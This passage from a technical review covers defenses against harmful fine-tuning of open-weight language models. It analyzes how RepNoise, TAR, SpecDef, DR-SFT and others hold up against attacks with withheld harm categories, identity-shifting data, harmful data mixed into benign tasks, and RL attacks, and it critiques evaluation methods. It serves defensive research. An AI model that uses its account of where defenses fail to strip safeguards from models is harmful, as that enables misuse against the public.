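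*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecDef, a defense that slows all training. Gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate is much above $1/L$, where $L$ measures how sharply the loss can curve. SpecDef increases $L$ by enlarging the dominant components of selected weight matrices, then adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. Anyone who trains the model then has to take smaller steps. In the study's formulas, the number of steps grows with $\sqrt{L}$ in a favorable case and $L^2$ in an unfavorable one, so making $L$ 100 times larger would multiply the steps by 10 to 10,000.

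The method needs no examples of harm, so it doesn't matter if a category is missing from the defender's list. It would slow training on reversal and shifting as much as training on the code, but it would also slow fine-tuning for every legitimate user. The study also proves that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training, though the model then grows in proportion to the changes to be undone. Giving up trainability therefore covers all categories, but only against attackers who don't know how to reverse the change.

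### Harmful behavior from harmless-looking data

Researchers have tested some defenses against fine-tuning on data with no harmful content, including the obedience attack described earlier, also called identity shifting. Security Vectors blocked that attack, but RepNoise prevented only about a quarter of the increase in harmfulness. RepNoise did worse still against Alpaca's ordinary instructions. Rosati and colleagues found that training on Alpaca raised the harmfulness score by 0.66 points on the five-point scale without the defense and by 0.97 with it. RepNoise's failures are unsurprising because its loss preserves the features of ordinary text, and both datasets consist of ordinary text.

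Harmless training can also weaken a defense without itself making the model harmful. Rosati and colleagues trained both models on the five harmless text-to-data tasks mentioned earlier, which made neither more harmful, and then attacked them with 1,000 BeaverTails examples. The undefended model's harmfulness reached 0.55 to 0.75, compared with 0.47 without the harmless training. The RepNoise model stayed at or below 0.08 after four of the tasks but reached 0.27 after the one that used news articles. Each task had only one run, so the higher score could be chance, but it suggests that evaluators should repeat the held-out attack after some ordinary fine-tuning.

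How harmful a dataset looks is a poor guide to its effect on undefended models too. *GradShield* (2026) reports that 75% of harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning on identity-shifting data, compared with 16% for another dataset that looked more harmful. Emergent misalignment is a related problem, although its narrow training data is itself harmful.

Harmful supervision can also be mixed into otherwise harmless examples. An and colleagues tested DR-SFT against three such mixtures, two with math problems and one with dialogue summaries. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with DR-SFT.

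| Model | Math, tested on HEx-PHI | Math, tested on BeaverTails | Summaries, tested on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.2 → 1.3 | 37.7 → 2.9 | 77.2 → 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.2 → 33.3 | 54.5 → 26.5 | 83.3 → 40.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 91.5 → 42.0 | 59.7 → 19.0 | 90.0 → 75.4 |

DR-SFT did better than the two other defenses on every mixture, and it protected Llama-2 almost completely when the harmless material was math. With dialogue summaries, however, between 41% and 75% of harmful requests still succeeded. When the attack used openly harmful examples, fewer than 4% of the same HEx-PHI requests had succeeded on each of the three models. Missing categories in the construction data are unlikely to explain this difference, because the harmful material came from the same source in both attacks. A defense that protects a category against openly harmful data can therefore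 fail on that category when the attack data takes another form.

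## Measurement choices that change the verdict

The form of the attack data is one of several choices that can reverse a result. The length of the attack is another. Suppose that fine-tuning on malware makes an undefended model harmful after about 100 steps. A defense built on malware examples delays this to about 500 steps, and one built on violent crime and privacy violation delays it to about 400. Three studies attack these models with malware data, each for a different number of steps, and get these invented scores:

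| Attack length | No defense | Crime-and-privacy defense | Malware defense | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 450 steps | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 3,000 steps | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Undefined |

The first study would report perfect transfer, the second almost none, and the third that neither defense works, yet all three would be describing the same models correctly. Comparing delays gives a more stable answer. The mismatched defense added a delay of 300 steps and the matched one 400, so about three quarters of the protection transferred.

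### The main studies compared

Published studies differ in many other ways, and the table lists the main ones using the six levels of difference from the first section. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced the toolkit in the last row, which runs a standard set of attacks on open-weight models. StrongREJECT, the metric in the last two rows, rates how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request, on a scale from 0 to 1.

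| Study | Construction data | Attack data | Level | Model | Attack budget | Metric | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosati and colleagues, RepNoise | BeaverTails without five categories | One withheld category | 2 | Llama-2-7B-chat | 1,000 examples, about 125 steps | BeaverTails classifier | 1 |
| Same study | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | 3 | Llama-2-7B-chat | 100 examples, about 50 steps | BeaverTails classifier | 1 |
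| Same study | BeaverTails | Toxic continuations | 4 | Llama-2-7B-chat | 351 examples, about 176 steps | Perspective API | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, SEAM | Seven BeaverTails categories | The other seven | 2 | Llama-2-7B | Five learning rates | BeaverTails classifier | Not reported |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, TAR for biology | Two collections of biology text | A third collection | 3 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 500 steps of 64 sequences | WMDP accuracy | 3 |
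| Same study, TAR for refusals | Anthropic's conversations | Toxic-DPO | 3 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 541 examples, ten passes | Jailbreak success | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues, GSU | Half the facts about 20 invented authors | The other half | 1 | Six models, 1B to 9B | 200 examples, ten passes | Extraction strength | 1 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | Medical web pages | PubMed articles | 3 | Their own, up to 1B | Tokens needed to match an unfiltered model | Loss on PubMed text | 1 |
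| Zloczower and colleagues, six defenses | BeaverTails | Other BeaverTails examples | 1 | Four models, 7B to 8B | 9,000 examples, 3,375 steps | StrongREJECT | 1 |
| Hossain and colleagues, seven defenses | Varies by defense | 1,350 examples from one corpus | Not controlled | Three models, 8B | Up to 1,024 steps | StrongREJECT | Best of 40 trials |

No two groups used the same combination of attack budget and metric, so their scores cannot be compared directly. RepNoise succeeded on withheld categories against attacks of about 125 steps, while Zloczower and colleagues ran attacks 27 times as long.

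### Attack budget

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps training. They applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four models. VAA is related to Vaccine but gives extra weight to the refusals a model forgets most easily. They then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful BeaverTails pairs for three passes, once at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 defended runs. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run.

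All 72 models were more harmful at the end of training than at release. The average StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

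VAA on Zephyr-7B was the exception. The defended model's harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate, but the model started with much less general ability than the undefended Zephyr (0.425 against 0.664). VAA did not keep harmfulness this low on the other models. Zloczower and colleagues point out that three passes is a limited budget, so a longer attack might have succeeded here too.

The study used one seed per run, so small differences between defenses mean little, but 72 increases out of 72 are hard to attribute to chance. It did not test RepNoise or any other defense that works by removing harmful information.

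The defenses and attacks in these experiments used different examples from the same dataset, so no category was held out. The experiments are closer to a large set of matched controls, and they show why a held-out test needs a matched control at the same budget. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defenses prevented between 0.001 and 0.013 points of harm. If a defense with a missing category had ended with a harm score of 0.526, its transfer ratio would be 2 compared with the weakest of the six and 0.15 compared with the strongest. Neither ratio is meaningful, because even the matched defenses prevented almost no harm. Without those controls, an evaluator might blame the 0.526 on the missing category.

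The evaluator therefore needs to find a range of budgets in which the undefended model becomes harmful and the matched defense still works, and compare defenses within that range. Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harmfulness against the amount of training. They take this practice from research on adversarial examples, where Nicholas Carlini and colleagues advise checking that doubling an attack's iterations does not make it more successful.

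Learning-rate warmup can make such a plot misleading. The attacks by Zloczower and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 337 steps, so the model at step 104 had trained at much lower learning rates than it would have in an attack planned to last 104 steps. Early points on the curve can therefore make a defense look stronger than it is against a short attack. To compare defenses at 100 steps, an evaluator should run attacks designed for 100 steps.

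The learning rate matters as much as the number of steps. In the 2026 study that introduced SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues counted the steps an attacker needed to raise a model's accuracy above 60% on WMDP's biology questions. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Learning rate | Undefended | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 93 | Not reached in 510 | Not reached in 510 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 30 | 40 | 126 |
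| $10^{-5}$ | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10 | 33 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR seems to resist the attack almost completely, with accuracy still at 30.7% when the attack ended. At five times that rate, it delayed the attacker by about 100 steps. In the developers' own tests of TAR, accuracy averaged 35.2% after attacks that mostly used 500 steps and still higher learning rates. The two studies used different versions of Llama 3 and possibly different attack data, which may explain some of the gap. Anyone claiming that TAR does or does not transfer to cybersecurity would have to specify which of these conditions they mean.

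### Chance and implementation

RepNoise scored 0.11, 0.75 and 0.77 under the same attack with three random seeds. The last two scores are higher than any the undefended model reached in the study's main results. The seed controls details, such as the order of the training examples, that one would not expect to determine whether a defense works.

Variation this large can produce a false result about transfer. Suppose a defense works with one seed in three, whether or not its construction data includes the tested harm category, and the evaluator runs each version once. In 1/3 × 2/3 of cases, or about 22%, only the version built with that category will work. The evaluator would then report that the defense doesn't transfer, although the missing category made no difference.

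Repeating the attack may not solve this problem. RepNoise's 15 low scores on withheld categories may all come from attacks on a single defended model, in which case they depend on one run of the defense. An evaluator should build the defense several times with different seeds and attack each version.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the published attacks on RepNoise and TAR with small changes. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the fine-tuning data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original evaluations. An attacker could make any of these changes without knowing how the defense works.

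Their work also led TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, to correct two mistakes. First, the data that TAR was supposed to preserve included hazardous text. Second, the developers had set different seeds for shuffling the training data, but a component of the Hugging Face training library replaced them with its default. As a result, the test attacks presented the data only in orders that had already appeared in the simulated attacks used to build the defense.

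With the seeds corrected, TAR held up consistently for about 500 steps across five runs of one 1,000-step attack, after which the results varied from run to run. The original evaluation was easier than intended because its attacks were more similar to the construction process than they seemed. The corrected results average three runs of each attack.

Two studies that name the same defense may not have tested the same thing. Hossain and colleagues used two versions of TAR. The simulated attacker takes 64 steps in the version from TAR's developers and one step in the version from the Targeted Vaccine code. For SDD, they used a learning rate 40 times the published one because the published rate had little effect. A held-out experiment avoids these problems only if it uses the same code and settings to build both the matched and the mismatched defense.

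### Which answers count as harmful

Rosati and colleagues scored the same answers in four ways, which shows how much the result depends on the metric. The answers came from Llama-2-7B-chat before an attack, after an attack with 10,000 BeaverTails examples, and after the same attack on a version defended with RepNoise. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Model | BeaverTails classifier (0–1) | GPT-4 judge (1–5) | Perspective API (0–1) | OpenAI moderation tool (0–1) |
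|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before attack | 0.05 | 1.23 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Original, after attack | 0.73 | 4.27 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| RepNoise, after attack | 0.12 | 1.81 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Share of the increase prevented | 90% | 81% | 178% | – |

If a study had used only OpenAI's moderation tool, the attack would have appeared to fail, leaving no measured harm for a defense to prevent. Both this tool and Perspective API mainly detect offensive language, so they can miss a polite explanation of how to pick a pocket. The judge's scores agreed fairly well with the classifier's, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for Perspective API and 0.17 for the moderation tool.

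The BeaverTails classifier seems the best of these for BeaverTails attacks, but it may be a poor choice for a held-out category from elsewhere. Its training data had no malware category, for example. If it gives working malicious code a low harm score, a defense that fails completely against malware will appear to transfer. The evaluator can check for this by running the classifier on known malware answers before the experiment.

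Two versions of the same metric can also give different results. Hossain and colleagues scored answers with two versions of StrongREJECT, one in which GPT-4o-mini followed a written rubric and one that used a smaller model trained to imitate such ratings. After harmful attacks, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 on the first and 0.76 on the second.

The verdict also depends on whether a study reports the average score across attacks or the highest. With the smaller judge, the version of TAR released by its developers averaged 0.41 over the harmful attacks, which looks like substantial protection compared with 0.76. With the rubric, TAR lowered the score under the most successful attack by only 0.12. The highest score is usually more relevant to safety, because an attacker needs just one method that works. For measuring transfer, it is better to compare both defenses under the same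 attack, because the most successful attack on each may differ.

### Broken text and general ability

A harmfulness classifier can give nonsense a high score. As a control, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a randomly initialized network with the architecture of Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 harmful examples. The classifier scored the network's outputs as high as 0.86, while the real model reached 0.74 in the same set of experiments. Without pretraining, the network couldn't help anyone commit a crime, but it had learned to imitate the text of harmful answers, and the classifier scored that resemblance as harm.

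The error can also go in the opposite direction, since the same classifier gave incoherent output a score of 0.00. A collapsed model may therefore look very dangerous or perfectly safe, depending on the kind of nonsense it writes. In a held-out test, a defense could seem to fail on the missing category, or to work as well on it as on the others, when the attack has actually made the model incoherent.

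Evaluators need to measure general ability as well as harmfulness, before and after the attack, to tell these cases apart. In results from Zloczower and colleagues, the strongest attack on Llama-2 raised the Vaccine model's harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and its ability from 0.451 to 0.537, so the attacker got a useful model. VAA on Qwen3 reached a harmfulness of 0.363 during the attack and then fell back to 0.241, while its ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. The harmfulness scores alone don't show how much less useful the second model is to an attacker.

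Low ability before the attack is also a warning sign, since a badly damaged model can resist any category of harm. The released version of TAR scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop occurred because TAR didn't always answer in the requested format, and it scored 24% when a judge model graded the answers. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, Targeted Vaccine reduced two Llama models to below 10%, about the score expected from guessing.

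Studies also treat collapse differently. The SpecDef study counts it as a success for the defense, because the attacker ends up with nothing useful. Hossain and colleagues choose the most harmful result that keeps at least 90% of the model's MMLU-Pro score. Without this limit, some attacks produced high harmfulness scores from nearly useless models. For example, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

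Both rules can be reasonable, but the choice between them can change whether a self-destruction defense appears to transfer. Suppose training on violent crime makes a model collapse, while training on malware makes it harmful but only slightly less capable. If collapse counts as success, the defense works against violent crime but fails to transfer to malware. If the evaluator discards collapsed models and compares only the harmfulness of the rest, a milder violent-crime attack may leave the model intact and just as harmful as the malware attack does, and the difference between the categories disappears. Reporting both harmfulness and capability for every attack lets readers apply either rule.

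The 10% limit also depends on the score from which the drop is measured. Hossain and colleagues use the model's score before the attack, which the defense has already lowered if the model is defended. So an attacked TAR model could count as useful with an MMLU-Pro accuracy of about 16%. An attacker would probably compare it with other downloadable models, not with TAR before the attack.

### Tuning on the attack

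A harm category missing from the construction data can still influence a defense through the choice of its settings. Developers usually try several combinations and keep the one that performs best against a test attack. For RepNoise, this search covered the weights of the loss terms, seven learning rates and three training lengths. If an evaluator withholds malware examples from the construction data but chooses the settings by running malware attacks, malware is no longer fully held out.

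Choosing the best of several runs can also make luck look like transfer. If a defense works with one seed in three regardless of its construction data, the chance that at least one of five runs works is $1 - (2/3)^5$, or about 87%. An evaluator who keeps the best of five defenses built without the tested harm category, but builds only one with it, will probably overestimate transfer.

Tamirisa and colleagues report that this kind of influence arose with TAR. They fixed many of their test attacks early but added others after finding that these broke intermediate versions of the defense. One of the added attacks mixes harmless and hazardous text, and they then included a version of it among TAR's simulated attackers. This is a sensible way to strengthen a defense, but the attack no longer tests how well TAR resists attacks it wasn't built against.

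To measure the effect of tuning a defense on an attack, Hossain and colleagues created a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, then searched for the settings of Booster and the one-step version of TAR that worked best against it. Under the weak attack, tuning Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Under the full-strength attack, every version of both defenses had harmfulness scores of at least 0.82, with or without tuning. The tuned settings worked well only against the weak attack, even though both attacks targeted the same kinds of harm.

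The remedy is to tune the matched and mismatched defenses with equal effort, using only categories available to the mismatched one. Attacks also need equal tuning effort across categories. If the evaluator tries 40 settings for malware and one for violent crime, the malware attack will probably do better even if the defense protects against both equally well.

### Supervised and reinforcement-learning attacks

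All the fine-tuning attacks in the comparison table are supervised, which means that the attacker supplies text for the model to imitate. In a reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker supplies prompts and a reward $r$, and the model writes its own answers. Training then follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p(\cdot \mid u;\, \theta)}\big[\, r(u,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(a \mid u;\, \theta) \,\big],$$

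where $u$ is a prompt and $a$ an answer. The construction data of most defenses in this field consists of harmful answers written in advance, so their loss functions describe the supervised case. Both Rosati and colleagues and Tamirisa and colleagues note that they tested only supervised attacks and that others need study.

It isn't obvious which kind of attack would be harder to resist. If a defended model refuses every malware prompt, all its answers earn the same low reward, so it has nothing to learn from. If it occasionally complies, the reward can make compliance more common even if the attacker supplies no examples of malware. The model would also be answering in its own style, so a defense that relies on recognizing the style of BeaverTails answers might miss those answers.

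Reinforcement learning is less promising for knowledge the model lacks, because the model would have to guess a correct answer before the reward could reinforce it. A defense could transfer across harm categories under one kind of attack but not the other, so an evaluator should report results for the two separately.

### What TamperBench standardizes

TamperBench solves many of these problems. It covers nine kinds of tampering, including ordinary and harmful fine-tuning, fine-tuning in French, and attacks that add standard jailbreak phrases to the training data. For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, it tries 40 settings, with learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ and up to 1,024 steps. It applies the same metrics and limit on lost ability to every model.

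Hossain and colleagues first tested 21 models, five of which were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by other researchers. For each of them, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while staying within the limit on lost ability. They then applied seven defenses themselves. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, models defended with Booster or SDD had an average score after harmful attacks within 0.04 of the undefended average.

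TamperBench does not vary the category of harm, however. Its main harmful attacks all take their 1,350 examples from one corpus. The French attack translates them and the jailbreak attacks reword them, but the subjects stay the same. The benchmark also does not control the defenses' construction data, since each defense follows its own recipe. A high score could mean that a defense's data lacked the relevant categories, or that the defense would have failed even with them.

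The benchmark would need fairly small changes to test transfer. The corpus comes from the PKU-SafeRLHF project, whose categories include cybercrime, so an evaluator could probably divide it by subject. The evaluator would build each defense twice, with and without cybercrime examples, keeping the total number of examples equal. TamperBench could then attack both versions and an undefended model with the cybercrime examples, using the same search over attack settings. Each defense would need several builds to average out variation between random seeds, and the search would multiply the compute for every build by 40. Finding strong settings on the undefended model and reusing them would take less compute, but it could underestimate what a determined attacker could do to the defended models.

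## How broad the construction data would have to be

If defenses fail on harms missing from their construction data, the obvious remedy is to include more of them. A defender can collect more examples in each category, cover more categories, or draw on more sources and formats, but more of one does not make up for a lack of another. A thousand extra BeaverTails answers about violent crime add nothing about malware, and malware examples in the BeaverTails style may not protect against malware data in a different style.

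### Examples per category

Rosati and colleagues measured the effect of dataset size by building RepNoise from 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 BeaverTails examples and attacking each version in six ways. The table gives harmfulness scores for these versions, the undefended model and the standard defense, which was built from 10,000 examples.

| Attack | Undefended | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
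| 1,000 examples at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 examples at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 examples at $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 examples at $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 examples at $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 examples at $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

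With 1,000 construction examples, scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.73, and the defense made a large difference only against the weakest attack. With 2,500, five of the six scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.12, but the strongest attack still reached 0.68.

The results at 5,000 are uneven. At the highest learning rate, an attack with 1,000 examples scored 0.4, while one with 10,000 scored 0.00. The 0.4 may be a misprint for 0.04, since every other score has two decimal places. The zeros may again come from a model that had stopped writing coherent text.

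Other differences between the versions make it hard to isolate the effect of quantity. If the smaller versions also trained for one pass in batches of 8, the 1,000-example version had about 125 training steps and the standard one 1,250, so the smaller one may have trained too briefly. More passes are not an easy fix, since a second pass over the 10,000 examples raised the score after the strongest attack from 0.12 to 0.78. Unlike the smaller versions, the standard version also had the attacker's own examples. Each score comes from a single build, and the defense varies greatly with the random seed.

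Spreading 2,500 examples evenly over 14 categories gives about 180 per category. Other defenses and settings need fewer. Security Vectors used 100 examples in all, and the repair with 230 HEx-PHI examples used about 21 per category.

### Number of categories

Published lists of harms differ greatly in length. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, has 12 categories. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 44, made by combining the categories of ten earlier datasets and splitting up the vague ones. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 314, drawn from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies.

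| List | Categories | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 11 | 330 instructions |
| AILuminate | 12 | Practice prompts and hidden test prompts |
| BeaverTails | 14 | 333,963 question-and-answer pairs |
| SORRY-Bench | 44, in 4 domains | 440 instructions |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 314, in 45 groups | 5,694 prompts |

Of these, only BeaverTails includes harmful answers. A defender who wanted to build a defense like RepNoise on data as broad as AIR-Bench would have to produce the harmful answers.

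The number of categories is a poor measure of breadth because the lists divide up harm differently. For example, HEx-PHI has a category for malware, but AILuminate has no separate category for computer crime, so malware would presumably count as a nonviolent crime. Zeng and colleagues compared three other benchmarks with their own 45 groups. HEx-PHI's 11 categories covered 23 groups, HarmBench's 7 covered 12, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight public datasets, covered 32. All three missed some groups, including non-consensual nudity and automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan.

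Combining existing datasets has limited benefit, partly because they concentrate on the same subjects. Xie and colleagues found that their ten source datasets together had about three times as many examples of fraud as of self-harm.

Refusal rates can also vary widely within a category. AIR-Bench tests how often models refuse harmful prompts, without any fine-tuning. Most models refused to write hate speech about age, but many often wrote it about gender or occupation. A defender could include "hate speech" in the construction data and still fail to cover much of it.

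Some evidence suggests that short lists are good enough for certain purposes. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) compared results from a dataset with 14 categories to results from SORRY-Bench, which has 44. Because the categories did not match one to one, the comparison used SORRY-Bench's four broad domains. In each domain, small models ranked similarly on both datasets. But the rankings can agree even if both datasets miss the same weakness.

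The held-out experiments with SEAM and RepNoise also suggest that a defender doesn't need examples from every category. If each category did need its own 180 examples, covering SORRY-Bench's list would require about 7,900 examples and covering AIR-Bench's about 56,000. No published experiment appears to have increased the number of categories while keeping the total number of examples fixed, which would show whether the extra categories help.

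### A possible case of thin coverage

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) attribute a failure directly to missing examples. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, they studied guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model, and found that fine-tuning on 2,000 ordinary Alpaca examples weakened these guards. Their proposed defense, FW-SSR, finds the directions in a guard's activations that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, then penalizes changes along those directions during fine-tuning. They estimated these directions from only 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones.

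For the guard WildGuard, the overall attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning but fell to 3.6% with the FW-SSR defense. For physical harm, however, the rate was 0% before and after ordinary fine-tuning and 10% with FW-SSR. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues attribute the increase to a lack of physical-harm prompts in the construction data and recommend deliberately sampling every category.

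The advice is sensible, but this result is weak support for it. All the category rates are multiples of 10% or 6.25%, which suggests 10 or 16 prompts per category, so the increase probably came from a single prompt. With 22 categories, one such change could easily happen by chance. The construction data did include prompts about improvised weapons and poisoning, which are forms of physical harm. It had nothing on expert advice, yet the defense brought the rate in that category back from 10% to 0%.

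### Sources and formats

The failures of RepNoise on HEx-PHI and toxic continuations suggest that the variety of sources and formats deserves at least as much attention as the number of categories. The easiest way to add variety is to reword existing examples. Xie and colleagues rewrote each of their 440 instructions in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, appeals to logic, simple ciphers and other languages. Models' compliance varied significantly between versions.

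Rewording prompts may do little for RepNoise, however, because the parts of its loss that suppress harmful text act on the answers. Rosati and colleagues exclude from those parts the tokens that a harmful example shares with its paired refusal, which are mostly the question. A defender would therefore need to vary the answers too, for example by using several models to write them and by including code as well as prose.

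Casper and colleagues note that look-ahead defenses each train against a narrow class of simulated attacks, and suggest that a more diverse set could make their resistance more general. They also warn that training after pretraining may have fundamental limits, in which case no amount of variety in the attacks would be enough.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose an evaluator tests $n$ held-out categories and the defense works on all of them. If a share $q$ of all harm categories would defeat it, and the evaluator drew the $n$ independently and at random, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

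$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Categories tested, none failing | Upper bound on the share that fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 44 | 7% |
| 314 | 1% |

RepNoise succeeded on five withheld categories, but it could still fail on almost half of all categories. SEAM's result is weaker evidence on this question because the attack mixed all seven held-out categories, so it counts as a single test, and the average could hide a failure on one category. To bring the upper bound on the share of categories where a defense fails below 5%, the defense would have to succeed on 59 separate categories without a failure.

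Even these figures are too optimistic, because real categories are not drawn at random. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) explains that benchmark designers usually define the categories first and then find or write prompts to match. A harm that nobody thought of therefore cannot be selected. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only known, predefined risks, while only two look for entirely unforeseen ones.

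Using several lists only partly solves this, since their designers tend to include the same harms. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) compares its categories with those of 17 other lists and finds them similar. It also says the team expects to need to update its own list frequently.

The categories are also not independent. If a defense preserves one general refusal mechanism, it may succeed or fail on many related categories together. In the extreme case, every category within a given SORRY-Bench domain would have the same result. Testing all 44 categories would then amount to four independent tests, one per domain, and the bound would be 53% instead of 7%. BeaverTails categories also share a source, so fourteen successes would be weak evidence that the defense works on harmful data from elsewhere.

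The formula also assumes that the evaluator can tell whether a category failed. If ten test prompts in a category produce no harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 26% by the same calculation. Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks typically report results without a margin of error.

A low bound can still leave an attacker many options. If a defense failed on 7% of AIR-Bench's 314 categories, an attacker would have about 22 to choose from. Yu and colleagues recommend weighting failure rates by how often real users make each kind of request. This is reasonable for estimating harm from ordinary use, but it could be misleading for harmful fine-tuning, where an attacker can pick a rare category because the defense is weak there.

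### What breadth costs

Broader construction data could make a model less useful. RepNoise, built on BeaverTails, already made Llama-2-7B-chat more cautious. On safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for the definition of a bomb, the share of full answers fell from 88% to 71%. Most of the drop came from an increase in answers that mixed help with refusal.

Adding categories such as legal, medical or financial advice could do more damage to trainability, because many people have good reasons to train a model on these subjects. Xie and colleagues note that some developers accept legal advice and others consider it too risky. Nobody appears to have measured how trainability changes as the list of harms grows. RepNoise's trainability tests used text-to-data tasks, which are unlike any harm on these lists.

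Extending a defense like RepNoise to some categories would take extra work. RepNoise requires a safe answer for every harmful one, and Rosati and colleagues found it much more fragile without these pairs. Llama-2-7B-chat could supply the safe answers for BeaverTails, but Zeng and colleagues found that models often comply with requests for professional advice, so they would not reliably produce the refusals needed for that category.

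Computing power is a much smaller obstacle. Rosati and colleagues estimated in 2024 that building RepNoise once from 10,000 examples would cost about 2.80 Canadian dollars in rented hardware.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns that publishing a dataset collected for defense could help attackers, especially if it is released with working attack code. Fraud data, for example, is hard to find and risky to create. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, the process may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also note that it is unclear whether finding training data is a real obstacle for attackers. If it is, publishing a broad, well-labeled collection would remove that obstacle.

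Keeping the data private reduces this danger but makes claims about transfer harder to check, because outsiders can't confirm that a category was missing from the data. A trusted third party could hold the collection, build the matched and mismatched defenses, and publish only the scores.

### Defenses that need no list of harms

No list of harm categories is complete, so a defense that doesn't need one would be better. Existing approaches reduce this dependence in different ways, but each has its own drawback.

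| Approach | What the defender must list | Effect of an omission |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, SEAM, TAR | Harms, with harmful answers | An attacker may be able to teach the missing harm |
| Vaccine and similar defenses | Harmful prompts, with refusals | Refusals of the missing harm get no direct reinforcement |
| SpecDef | Nothing | None, but all training becomes slower |
| Approved domains only | Permitted tasks | Legitimate users can't train on the missing task |

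Perturbation defenses such as Vaccine use prompts and refusals, which are safer and easier to collect than harmful answers. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a newer defense of this kind for hosted fine-tuning. The provider trains the model on refusals before seeing any customer data or knowing how much of it will be harmful. By contrast, Antibody, the hosted defense from Nguyen and colleagues, also needs examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

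So far, data that is easier to collect has given weaker protection. When Rosati and colleagues tested Vaccine against an attack with 1,000 BeaverTails examples, it lowered harmfulness from 0.47 to 0.28 at the lowest learning rate. It made almost no difference at the two higher rates, where harmfulness was 0.70 and 0.72 with Vaccine and 0.73 and 0.74 without it. Ordinary training on 10,000 refusals did worse, scoring 0.75 even at the lowest rate. More refusals are therefore unlikely to help much without a better method for using them.

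A provider that hosts the model can also try to restore its safety after fine-tuning. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes ways to do this without retraining from scratch. But the provider first has to notice the damage, which requires test prompts about the relevant harm.

SpecDef, the later defense from Rosati and colleagues, avoids the need to list harms by slowing all training. The alternative is to list what users may do. In the immunization framework, protection against harmful fine-tuning is one case of domain authorization, in which a developer controls the domains where a model can be used or trained. For example, a developer might approve translation and customer service and block training on everything else, which would include malware even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

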